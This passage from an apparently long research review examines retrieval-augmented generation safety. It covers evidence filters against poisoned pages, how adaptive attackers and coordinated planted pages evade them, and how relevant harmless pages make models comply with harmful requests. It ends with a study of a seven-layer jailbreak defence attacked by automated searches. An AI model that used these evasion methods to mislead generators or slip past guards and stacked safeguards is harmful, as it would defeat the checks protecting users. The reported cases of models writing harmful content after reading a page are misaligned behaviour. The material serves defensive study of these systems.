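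An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it, can try to mislead the generator without producing the sign that the filter measures. Choudhary and colleagues built such attacks against their own filter, and up to 35% succeeded. The attacks needed full access to the model and the other passages, took up to 10,000 seconds of computing per question, and were tested on only 20 questions from each collection. The results are a poor guide to what a typical attacker could do now, but they show that a passage can influence the generator without being conspicuous to the filter.

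Coordination between planted pages is easier for the defender to overlook. If several pages make the same false claim, removing any one barely changes the answer, so the leave-one-out score stays low for all of them. Kumar and colleagues call this the central known weakness of their method. They propose repeating the test after each removal but have not measured how well that works. An attacker might also find a page that misleads the generator but not the stand-in. This is harder when the stand-in closely resembles the generator, whereas a verdict-based filter is easier to attack when it closely resembles the generator.

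### True pages that change the answer

An effect-based filter detects pages that change the generator's answer, and true pages can do this too. If a generator wrongly answers that zinc supplements have no side effects, a sound study that corrects it will change the answer as much as a false page would. The first term of RAGuard's score would be the same for both. Only the second term, the fall in uncertainty, could distinguish them, and Kumar and colleagues have not yet published a test of each term separately.

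In Kumar and colleagues' tests with the hardened retriever and 30% of the documents poisoned, the correct page was among the top five for 31.8% of questions before filtering and 27.4% afterwards. The filter removed about one in seven of the correct pages that the search had found. With the ordinary retriever, filtering did not change the figure. Kumar and colleagues note that the filter can remove the most informative passage, particularly when no other passage contains the fact that settles the question.

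FilterRAG also lowered accuracy. With Llama 3 as the generator, no poisoned text got past the filter on HotpotQA, but only 53.6% of answers were correct, compared with 66.5% when the collection was clean. Edemacu and colleagues attribute their filters' accuracy losses mainly to clean texts misclassified as poisoned. With GPT-4, accuracy on the same questions fell by only 3.8 percentage points, perhaps because it could answer more of them from memory.

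The attention filter lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on current-events questions from 69.8% to 63.0% when there was no attack. Choudhary and colleagues set the threshold to favour removing too much, reasoning that losing one sound passage seldom matters when several others contain the same information. That is reasonable for well-documented facts but riskier for new ones. Shen and colleagues' search for the largest consistent group of documents has the same weakness. If nine older pages repeat outdated advice and one new trial contradicts them, the system will discard the trial.

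### When the filter and the generator hold the same false belief

A verdict-based filter could also discard true pages because it shares a false belief with the generator. Suppose both learned the false claim that zinc prevents miscarriage, and the search returns a sound study that finds no such effect. The filter rejects the study as unreliable, and the generator, which never sees it, repeats the claim. Here the joint failure starts when the filter blocks a true document, rather than when it lets a false one through.

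In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models reject evidence that contradicts their beliefs. They repeatedly asked seven models, without evidence, whether claims were true, and counted a model as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. They then gave each model accurate evidence on the claims it had got wrong and false evidence on those it had got right.

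| Model | Accepts accurate evidence when confidently wrong | Accepts accurate evidence when wrong but unsure | Resists false evidence when confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8% | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.7% | 60.0% | 56.3% |
| Phi-4 | 42.8% | 58.6% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 47.4% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.4% | 27.3% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.7% | 57.6% | 40.2% |
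| Llama-3-8B | 30.8% | 40.2% | 30.0% |

Every model kept most of its confident errors even when given accurate evidence. This supports the first half of the worry, that a model judging evidence by its existing beliefs would often reject a correction.

GPT-4o mini gave up confident, correct beliefs about 60% of the time when given false evidence, but gave up confident, incorrect beliefs only 25% of the time when given accurate evidence. Resistance to changing beliefs therefore doesn't explain all the results in the table. Differences in the evidence may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o wrote the false evidence specifically to contradict the truth, while the accurate evidence came from real fact-checks and may have been less direct.

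The results also differ by subject. On events after their training, Llama-3-8B corrected 95% of its confident errors and Phi-4 only 24%. Size also helps, at least within the Llama 3 family, where the 70-billion-parameter version balanced its beliefs against evidence much better than the smaller ones. Current models may do better than any of the seven tested.

When a filter wrongly rejects a true page, it causes the generator's error only if the generator would have accepted the correction. Suppose a generator is confidently wrong on 1,000 questions, and the search has found a page with the truth for each. If the generator accepts corrections 40% of the time, it will give 400 right answers with no filter. Suppose a filter then rejects 600 of the pages. If these are exactly the pages the generator would have ignored, the system still gives 400 right answers. If the filter's rejections are independent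 of which pages the generator would ignore, it gives 160. If the filter rejects all 400 pages that would have corrected the generator, the system gives no right answers.

A filter that rejects the same true pages the generator would ignore therefore does little extra damage. Replacing it with a filter that passes every true page would not help much, since the generator would still repeat the other 600 errors. The developer would have to improve how the generator uses evidence, or check its answers against an outside source.

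Even so, discarding a page that the generator would have ignored has a drawback, because a later check that compares the answer with the documents can no longer detect the conflict between them. A user who reads the cited sources won't see the disagreement either.

Sun and colleagues asked their models to judge claims, not documents, so the table doesn't show how often an actual filter would reject documents. A model might disagree with a study and still recognise it as relevant evidence. A filter trained to judge relevance alone may therefore be safer, although it will also pass relevant falsehoods.

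Kim and colleagues found a case in which a model's wrong guess kept the correct evidence from reaching any filter. Their medical system has the model reason about a question first, then uses that reasoning to rewrite the search query. For one sick child, the model first guessed parvovirus B19. The search was based on that guess, and the system never retrieved evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection.

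Their data also show that generators often leave good evidence unused, so an answer can omit a fact even when the filter delivers a page that supports it. GPT-4o cited 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama-3.1-8B cited 27.4%. When GPT-4o had a passage supporting an essential fact but didn't cite it, its answers included 58.8% of those facts, compared with 63.2% when it had no documents.

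### Quality checks that discard evidence

False blocks are especially likely when a question takes several steps to answer. To find out which hospital employs the leader of a zinc trial, a system needs one page that names the leader and another that names the leader's employer. The second page may not mention zinc, so a filter that judges pages one at a time can easily reject it.

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested 450 configurations of RAG systems. Some checked draft answers for invented claims and poor quality, and when a draft failed, the system refined its evidence and tried again. In one extreme example, the refinement removed 14 of the 15 passages for a multi-step question.

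Levy and colleagues report that answers were most faithful to the retrieved documents with both checks off, but only slightly. They scored 0.905, compared with 0.894 with both checks on, on a scale where 1 means that the documents support every claim. GPT-5.1 assigned these scores, which agreed only moderately with another model's. However, more answers exactly matched the reference answer with both checks on (18.6%) than with both off (9.3%). The test had only a few dozen questions, so neither difference is reliable. The lost passages show that a quality check can remove evidence it should protect, but the study doesn't establish that such checks do more harm than good.

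The study is more convincing about the effect of combining several improvements. Based on their separate results, three changes to the retrieval stages should together have raised a standard measure of search quality by 47%, but the combined system gained only 17%. Levy and colleagues think the benefits of some changes overlap. For instance, a component that re-sorts the search results already provides part of the benefit of another change. A developer who tests a filter in an otherwise bare system could overestimate its value for the same reason.

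### What a filter trained on expert labels did for answers

By contrast, the medical filter of Kim and colleagues used labels from people rather than from the generator. Its F1 score of 0.623 was higher than that of both untrained models, but the filter still makes many mistakes, and the score doesn't show whether it improves answers.

Kim and colleagues tested it together with the rewritten search queries. One test used 1,278 published clinical cases. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the same model without documents.

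| Generator | Ordinary retrieval | Filter and rewritten queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Separate tests on Llama models found that the filter and the rewritten queries both contributed to the gains. Ordinary retrieval hurt the strongest model most. The two changes recovered most of that loss, but the model still did better without documents. On a broader set of medical questions, all nine generators did better with the improved system than with ordinary retrieval, but the two most accurate did no better than they did without documents.

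Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what common medical collections contain, so retrieved documents add little and can still mislead. In that case, a filter mainly protects the generator from misleading documents. It could still be useful for recent guidelines or patient records, which no model has seen in training and which these tests seldom covered.

Experts also examined what the filter let through. In 27 of the clinical cases, the share of cited passages that were relevant rose from 49.0% to 63.7%, which still left more than a third irrelevant. The number of cases with no relevant passage among the top eight rose from five to six. In a sample of 45 cases, the share of factually correct statements rose from 87.4% to 91.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

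These experiments used irrelevant passages rather than planted falsehoods, so they don't show whether expert labels help a filter catch planted falsehoods. They do show that better evidence doesn't always prevent the most serious errors. In a blinded review of 40 dermatology cases, the system missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases with no documents, six with ordinary retrieval, and six with the filter and rewritten queries. The totals don't show whether these were the same six cases each time.

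## Harmless pages that lead to harmful answers

An evidence filter checks a document for problems such as false claims, hidden instructions or irrelevance. But an accurate, relevant and well-meant page can still make a generator more willing to answer a harmful request. The user can then get a harmful answer even though the filter judged the page correctly.

### Pages that argue against the request

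Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, matched 1,405 real web pages to 320 harmful requests. Unlike poisoned documents, these pages were unaltered. The researchers kept only pages that GPT-4 rated at least 3 out of 5 for relevance to the request. GPT-4 also rated each page's stance from 1 (opposes the requested act) to 5 (provides what was requested).

Nawal and colleagues then put the requests to eight open models under four conditions.

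| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No page | The request |
| Pasted page | The page's text and the request in one message |
| Fetch and answer | A link and the request in one message, so the model fetches the page with a tool and then answers |
| Fetch first | The link in one message and the request in the next |

GPT-4o scored each answer for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 means the answer fully refused, a 2 that it gave a warning or general information, a 3 that it engaged with the request without proper caution, a 4 that it included some clearly prohibited content, and a 5 that it fully complied. Two people rescored 400 answers, and their scores agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's.

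The table shows the average scores when models fetched a page and answered in one step.

| Page | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Relevant, opposes the act | 2.25 |
| Relevant, neutral | 2.71 |
| Relevant, enables the act | 2.91 |
| Off-topic, any stance | 1.72 |

As expected, enabling pages raised the score, but opposing pages raised it too. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B refused to rewrite a Wikipedia article to accuse Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas. After fetching a fact-check that refutes the accusation, it wrote the passage and added citation numbers that don't appear in the fact-check.

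The effect varied widely between models. Opposing pages raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 1.68 to 2.65, while Gemma-3-12B's fell from 2.02 to 1.97. The increase was statistically reliable for five of the eight models.

The average increase of 0.45 may also be too high. Nawal and colleagues estimated a range for each model's increase by resampling the requests. For four of the eight models, the entire range is below the difference between the published averages. For Qwen2.5-14B, the averages differ by 0.97, but the range is 0.44 to 0.87. The midpoints of the eight ranges average about 0.26.

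Most closed models showed a much smaller effect. Opposing pages raised the score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3 (whose weights are in fact public), and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. These figures exclude requests for copyrighted text. On those requests, opposing pages lowered most of these models' scores, in one case by 3.38 points. The open-model averages include them, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

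The design has other limits. Each stance level uses different pages, which may differ in length, style or authority as well as stance. The user supplies the link, so the main results don't show how often a model would find such a page itself. When Nawal and colleagues gave 11 models an optional web tool and no link, the share of harmful requests for which a model tried to fetch a page ranged from 1.4% (o4-mini) to 85.1% (Qwen2.5-3B).

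### Where the harmful detail comes from

Nawal and colleagues propose that a relevant page brings up the topic and the model then adds harmful detail from its own knowledge. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, using 100 requests for each. Opposing pages raised the harm score on 26 requests for the smaller model and 28 for the larger. In those cases, the pages scored about 2 on the harm scale while the models' answers scored more than 4, so most of the harm didn't come from the pages.

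They also removed each model's tendency to refuse, had it answer without a page, and compared the result with these answers. In 21 of 25 cases, the answer shared more vocabulary with this "unlocked" version than with the page. That is weaker evidence, because two attempts at the same harmful task would probably share more words with each other than with a page opposing it.

In a more convincing test, Nawal and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous terms in each page opposing the act with neutral ones, while keeping the page's arguments. They then estimated the probability of a refusal from the first word of the answer.

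| What the model reads with the request | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 92% |
| Opposing page | 18% | 30% |
| Same page with the dangerous terms replaced | 65% | 81% |
| Unrelated page | 77% | 79% |

The rewritten pages still contained the warnings, so the warnings can't be the main reason the models stopped refusing. However, the test measured refusals only roughly, by counting any answer that began with "I" as a refusal. It also used only requests for which the page had already raised the harm score, so the drop in the second row is larger than it would be for a typical request.

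For Qwen2.5-7B, opposing pages raised the score on 15.6% of the requests the model could answer when unlocked and 34.5% of the others. This fits the explanation less well, because if stored knowledge drives the effect, the pages should matter most for requests the model can answer. Nawal and colleagues point out that the model already gave more harmful answers to those requests, which left less room for an increase. This is plausible, but after they adjusted for the score without a page, the link with stored knowledge was clear only for the larger model.

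The off-topic pages came from just 15 sources, on malware for cash machines, the drug MDMA and a flaw in Linux. Many were about dangerous activities, but they didn't raise the average score for requests on other subjects. Even a page with dangerous content therefore seems to raise the score only when it matches the request.

Off-topic pages could also lower the score because models refuse when the documents lack the answer. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave models random harmless pages, this was the only reason given in many refusals. Phi-4 refused one violent request because its documents were about gardening. The models in Nawal's main test might have done the same, since the prompt instructed them to answer "based on the content". But scores also stayed low in a separate test without that instruction, in which six models fetched an article about bicycles before receiving the harmful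 request.

Models also gave more harmful answers when they fetched a page and answered in one step than when they fetched the page before receiving the request, with average harm scores of 2.66 and 2.44 across all relevant pages. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request after it has begun to act on it. Adding a harmless exchange before the one-step version produced only about a third of the reduction, so an extra turn alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3 was an exception and was more harmful when it fetched first. Fetching first is easy when a user pastes in a link, but an ordinary RAG system can't do it because it needs the request in order to search.

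### Do safe documents cause unsafe answers elsewhere?

In a larger study, An and colleagues asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. The share of unsafe answers rose markedly for eight of the models. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and 81.8% of the unsafe answers came with documents that two model judges had classified as safe. With safe documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of unsafe answers stayed below 1%.

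A perfect document filter could have done little to reduce unsafe answers, because only 5.3% of the questions retrieved an unsafe document. If the filter had removed all the documents for those questions, and Llama-3-8B had then answered them as it did without retrieval, its rate of unsafe answers would have fallen only from 9.2% to about 7.5%.

Like Nawal and colleagues, An and colleagues saw models add harmful knowledge from their own memory. They also saw models put harmless information to harmful use, so the harmful detail doesn't always come from the generator's memory. For example, one model turned a page about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading the police.

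Indira Saravanan and Fraser's RAG-Safety-Bench separates these possibilities more cleanly. It tests models with pages that contain the harmful answer and, separately, with pages on the same topic that lack it. The pages without the answer clearly increased the share of harmful answers for only one of five models, Qwen-2.5-7B. For Phi-4, the share rose slightly from a very low level, and for the other three it was about the same as without documents or lower.

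This study and Nawal's agree on the three models they share, although their results appear to conflict. Qwen2.5-7B became more harmful in both, while neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Gemma-3-12B showed a reliable increase from pages that lacked the harmful answer. The type of request may also matter. The requests in RAG-Safety-Bench are for specific facts from Wikipedia, which a small model may not know, whereas some in Nawal's study are for writing that a model can compose without special knowledge.

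Studies disagree more clearly about whether the content of the page matters at all. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found that several small models and GPT-4o mini refused fewer harmful requests when they could search. On one test, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to 85% with access to Wikipedia. They concluded that the loss of safety depends little on what the search returns. The off-topic results in the two later studies are strong evidence against this, because those studies changed the documents directly.

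Evidence on more recent commercial systems is less specific. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 systems on 2,400 hazardous scientific questions. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of them, but o3 Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, refused only 45.0%. Gemini Deep Research refused slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro (63.1% against 58.0%), but the answers it gave were more harmful, averaging 3.01 out of 5 compared with 2.33.

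These comparisons are between whole products, which may differ in instructions and training as well as web access. The pages the products found may also have contained dangerous information. The results therefore don't show that harmless pages caused the difference, though they are a good reason to test search systems separately from the models behind them. No published study appears to have repeated the opposing-page test on the leading models of late 2026.

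### A filter that reads only the page

Nawal and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 3 8B, the guard model that da Cruz Filho and colleagues used as a teacher. When it read each page without the request, it flagged 18.8% of opposing pages and 39.4% of enabling ones. In a second test, on somewhat fewer pages, it flagged 37.0% and 53.7%. The smaller set can't account for such a large difference, so the rates probably also depend on how the page is presented to the guard.

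Filters are usually right to pass an opposing page, although passing an enabling page may well be a mistake. One opposing page was an emergency plan for responding to bomb threats, which a fire warden has good reason to read. After fetching it, Qwen2.5-14B wrote a bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page.

The harm here comes from combining the page with a particular request. The filter has classified the page correctly, so this isn't a shared blind spot in the usual sense. Suppose a search returns the emergency plan for 1,000 requests, 980 from people responsible for safety and 20 from people who want to write a threat. The generator would refuse all 20 without the plan, but it complies with five when given the plan. A filter that reads only the page has to treat all 1,000 requests alike, whatever data it was trained on. It can either pass the plan and allow five harmful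 answers, or block it and deprive 980 people of a useful document.

An evaluator who counts every page that preceded a harmful answer as a filter miss will include harmless pages and overestimate how many failures the filter and generator share.

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a document filter in a working search system. Their generator was a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that they had trained to answer questions using search. On 313 harmful requests, it gave harmful answers 36.3% of the time with no filter and 35.2% with a filter that removed unsafe documents. Blocking unsafe search queries instead reduced the rate to 31.1%. Training the generator to be safe as well as accurate reduced it far more, to 0.2%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

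### Reading the request and the page together

An evidence filter often reads the question along with the passage, so it could in principle detect a dangerous combination. When Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard both the harmful request and the page, it stopped 86.1% of the pairs. It stopped none of 488 harmless pairs.

But the guard flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests when it read them alone, about 11 percentage points more than when it also read the page. Almost all of the drop came from pages that the guard judged safe. Among requests that it flagged when reading them alone, the guard stopped 99.6% of the request-page pairs when it judged the page unsafe, but only 78.2% when it judged the page safe. A page that looks safe can therefore make a guard less likely to flag a harmful request, much as it can make a generator less likely to refuse one.

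*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in five models acting as guards. Adding five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests changed the guards' verdicts in 10.9% of cases on average, and about 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. A single passage caused much of the effect, and asking the guards to reason for longer helped only slightly.

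A distilled filter could inherit the same weakness if reassuring pages skewed the generator's labels for the training pairs. Nobody appears to have tested this. A developer can reduce the risk by checking the request on its own before the search begins.

When Nawal and colleagues replaced each harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, the guard stopped only 35.0% of the pairs. The drop shows that the guard had relied mainly on the wording of the request to detect intent. The test recorded only the guard's verdicts and no answers, so it doesn't show whether the other 65% led to harm. A summary of a page that opposes a crime is probably harmless, so many of those passes were likely correct.

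A guard model can miss a harmful task even when it reads every step. *AgentHazard* (2026) splits harmful computer tasks into steps that look harmless on their own. No guard model flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone, and the best flagged only 27% after reading all the steps.

Training on matched examples might help. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) describes this approach for models that read images. Each image appears once with a question that is harmful only when combined with the image, and once with a harmless question. The model learns to refuse the first and answer the second, so it can't succeed by rejecting the image itself. A developer could train an evidence filter the same way, by pairing the bomb-threat plan with both a fire warden's question and a request to write a threat.

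Another option is to check the finished answer, where any harm would be visible. When Nawal and colleagues used Llama Guard for this, the share of answers that scored 3 or more for harm and reached the user fell from 46.4% to 5.1%. But Llama Guard's false-positive rate on these answers was 21% to 25%, compared with 7% to 9% on answers written without a page.

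## A seven-layer jailbreak defence measured under attack

The developer of a system that checks the request, the retrieved page and the finished answer needs to know how well these layers work together. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this for seven jailbreak safeguards. They attacked each safeguard alone, tried the same prompts on all seven, and then attacked the assembled stack. The results apply to evidence filters only by analogy, but the study's controls show how easily a correlation between two layers can mislead an evaluator.

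### Seven safeguards and two small models

The safeguards protect a "target" model, which answers the user. They run in this order:

| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks a prompt that contains a stretch of text the target finds very improbable |
| Token-anomaly check | Blocks unusual-looking text, using a statistic that involves no model |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the prompt from the target's internal activity partway through its network |
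| Early-layer probe | Does the same from an earlier point in the network |
| Guard model | Checks both the prompt and the answer, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard model |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds a standing instruction that encourages the target to refuse |
| Perturbation aggregator | Has the target answer four copies of the prompt with some characters changed, then follows the majority on whether to refuse |

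The first four have adjustable thresholds. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each one to block about 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

The main target was Vicuna-7B, and the second was Llama-2-7B-chat. Both are open models from 2023 with seven billion parameters, far smaller and weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose Vicuna as the main target because it refuses relatively little. If a model almost never gives a harmful answer, a layered defence around it produces too few failures to measure how they correlate.

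The attacks were automated searches, given the identity of the defence, that repeatedly adjusted their prompts to get past it. Yang, by contrast, tested judges of agent actions without an adaptive attacker. The main search tried 100 harmful requests against each safeguard in three separate runs, for 300 attempts per safeguard. An automated grader classified each answer as harmful or not.

### Three measurements of shared failure

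Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that researchers can easily confuse:

- **Shared vulnerable requests:** whether the same harmful requests get past each layer when the attacker targets the layers separately, with a different prompt for each.
- **Failure on the same input:** whether one prompt gets past both layers. The formula that links φ to the joint failure rate describes this quantity.
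- **Breaches of the assembled stack:** how many requests get through when the attacker targets all the layers at once.

An earlier version of their own paper measured shared vulnerable requests but described the result as failure on the same inputs.

A small invented example shows why none of these predicts the others. An attacker has ten harmful requests and faces two layers.

| System | Requests that beat each layer in separate attacks | Successful prompts that also beat the other layer | Requests that beat the assembled pair |
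|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| D | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In systems A and B, the attacker can get every request past either layer on its own, but a prompt written for one layer always fails against the other. A search for prompts that beat both layers finds none in system A and six in system B.

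In systems C and D, the search finds prompts that get past one layer for requests 1 to 5 and past the other for requests 6 to 10, then runs out of time. Each of these ten prompts would also have worked on the layer it wasn't found against. The layers in system C only inspect prompts, so all ten work against both layers together. In system D, one layer rewrites each prompt before passing it to the other, and only two of the ten still work.

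The same distinctions apply to planted documents. An attacker might be able to mislead both a filter and a generator about zinc, but only by using a different page for each. In the example of 1,000 misleading documents, J counts the cases where both fail on the same page.

### Correlation with no safeguards

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each safeguard on Vicuna separately, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646 for the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model. From these figures alone, the safeguards appear to share serious weaknesses.

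To check, they ran the same search three times on Vicuna with no safeguards and compared which requests succeeded in each run. The correlations between runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. These correlations arise mostly because Vicuna answers some harmful requests more readily than others. They can't reflect a weakness that safeguards share, because there were no safeguards in these runs.

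Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a φ above 0.620, but by no more than 0.026. The three baseline correlations differed by up to 0.094, and the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.343 wide. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the correlation between any two safeguards from the correlation between two attacks on an undefended model.

With a φ of about 0.6, the safeguards' failures are still strongly correlated, so the product rule would greatly underestimate how many requests get past both layers. But the figure gives no reason to think that one combination of mechanisms shares a special blind spot, because two layers that did nothing would also have a φ of about 0.62 in this test.

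The six pairs that included the guard model had a much lower φ, from 0.014 to 0.110. The guard let through only 3% of attempts, which severely limits how high φ can go, so these low values don't show that the guard fails on different requests from the other layers. For the guard and the likelihood filter, which let through 72%, the maximum φ is about 0.11. The measured value was 0.110, so nearly every request that got past the guard probably got past the likelihood filter too.

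A baseline from two runs can be misleading. On Llama-2, the first two runs correlated at 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that. A third run correlated with the others at 0.237 and 0.171, which lowered the average to 0.304, a figure that eight pairs exceeded. The comparison is uninformative for Llama-2 because the search succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so a few different outcomes could change φ a great deal.

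In the earlier version of the study, from August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 without this baseline. They also used the same random choices in searches against different safeguards, so two searches could follow the same path and produce almost identical results if neither safeguard affected them. In the later version, each search has its own random choices.

### Errors in the grading

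An unreliable grader can also change φ. When the main grader judged the same answer twice, its two verdicts on harmfulness differed 4.7% of the time. Alotaibi and Ahmed had it judge each distinct answer five times and used the majority verdict. They also gave identical answers the same label, so that grading errors could not create a false difference between two safeguards.

The grader refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had succeeded. A second model judged 167 of the 240 harmful. If the researchers had counted all 240 as harmless, they would have underestimated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

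One of the researchers also labelled 618 answers without seeing the automated grader's labels. The researcher labelled 494 of them harmful, and the grader labelled 402 harmful. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the grader's overall error rate is probably lower than in this sample. When the human labels replaced the automated ones, the baseline fell to 0.594 and no pair without the guard exceeded it.

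### How much of the correlation comes from difficulty

Alotaibi and Ahmed next asked how much of the correlation came from shared difficulty, the cause Eckhardt and Lee described for correlated failures in redundant software. They measured each request's difficulty by how often it succeeded against the undefended target.

On Vicuna, the average φ for the 15 pairs without the guard was 0.585. Adjusting for difficulty reduced it by 71%, to 0.171. On Llama-2, the same adjustment reduced φ by only 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187.

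Three runs give only a rough measure of a request's difficulty, especially when most attempts fail, so adjusting for that measure leaves some of the effect of difficulty in place. This could explain the smaller reduction on Llama-2 even if its safeguards don't share more blind spots. It could also explain part of the remaining 0.171 on Vicuna.

A second method gave a higher estimate of the requests' share of the correlation on Vicuna. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted a model that works like Eckhardt and Lee's, except that each safeguard has its own strength. It predicted an average φ of 0.487, or 83% of the observed value. The two methods measure slightly different things, but in both, the requests account for most of the correlation on Vicuna.

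The remaining association doesn't reliably identify which safeguards share a weakness. In the earlier version, which adjusted for difficulty differently, only the two probes remained clearly associated. When the researchers used the majority of five grader verdicts, two other pairs also passed the test. When they set the thresholds on outside data, the test no longer worked for the pair of probes, and only the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe passed as a pair.

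### Layers that changed almost nothing

To measure failures on the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran eight searches on Vicuna, one against each safeguard and one against the undefended model. They collected each search's final prompts for 100 requests and tested all 800 prompts on every safeguard and on the undefended model.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | φ with the undefended model | Prompts that led to a harmful answer |
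|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 73.5% |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly check | 7 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0.440 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 | 1.4% |

Each of the first four safeguards in the table returned the target's original answer to at least 770 of the 800 prompts, so adding any one of them barely changed how the system responded to attacked inputs.

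The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe also had a φ of 1.000 with each other, because neither had blocked anything and φ was comparing Vicuna's answers with themselves. An evaluator who saw only that figure might conclude instead that the two defences had identical blind spots. Including the undefended model in the test makes the actual cause obvious.

The refusal-priming prompt changed the answers to all but three prompts, yet the share of harmful answers fell by only about two percentage points. A layer can therefore have a much lower φ than the inactive layers and still provide little protection.

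A high block rate can be just as misleading. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, yet its φ with the undefended model was 0.965. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway, as in the J = 100 case from the example of 1,000 misleading documents. The token-anomaly check blocked only 295 prompts, but its φ of 0.520 suggests it stopped many that would have succeeded.

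These results come from a single run, so their uncertainty is hard to judge. They also depend on the thresholds, which a developer could set more strictly.

### Predicted and measured protection

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked stacks of these layers. They predicted each result by counting the requests that had bypassed every layer in the stack when each layer was attacked separately. The table compares their prediction and measurement for Vicuna with the product rule's prediction, calculated here from the layers' individual rates.

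| Stack | Product rule | Beat every layer separately | Got past the assembled stack | Got past the best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six layers, without the guard | 14% | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly check | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 55% | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 55% | 67% | 76% | 73% |
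| Token-anomaly check and perturbation aggregator | 48% | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Without the guard, the product rule predicts that 14% of requests get through the six remaining layers, but 57.3% did. The share of requests that beat every layer when each was tested alone was 47.3%, a closer estimate but still too low. The six layers together let through fewer requests than the best single layer, which let through 64.7%. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone.

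With the guard included, all the figures are so low that the study can't establish whether the other six layers help. The guard alone let through 3.0% of attempts and the full stack 2.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 300 attempts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between predicted and measured rates to interactions between layers. Much of it may simply come from variation between runs, since a search that succeeds on a request in one run can fail on the same request in the next, even when the target is identical.

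On undefended Vicuna, a single run succeeded on about 74% of requests, and two runs correlated at 0.620. By the joint-rate formula, both runs succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%, of requests. An evaluator who treated the two runs as attacks on two different layers would predict that 67% of requests get through, although the true rate is 74%.

This gap of seven percentage points appears even without layers that could interact, and it is about as large as the gaps of seven to nine points for the four pairs. The prediction for six layers uses six separate searches, each of which can miss a request by chance, so its gap should be wider. The measurements show that this way of predicting a stack's performance is too optimistic, but they are weak evidence that interactions made the layers less secure.

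The result on Llama-2 was similar. Without the guard, 6.3% of requests got past the assembled stack, compared with 1.3% predicted from separate attacks and 5.3% for the best layer alone. With the guard, none of the 300 attempts succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed claim only that they found no successful attack within the search's limits.

Results from the earlier version of the study justify their caution. The predicted attack success rate for the six-layer stack on Vicuna was 19%, but the direct attack never succeeded because the search couldn't find a prompt that satisfied all six layers at once. In the later version, which used new thresholds and a revised experiment, the direct attack succeeded 57.3% of the time. A low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak search as to a strong defence.

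### Refusals that no single layer caused

The evidence for interactions is much better on harmless requests. The researchers didn't run a search on these, so random differences between searches can't explain the results.

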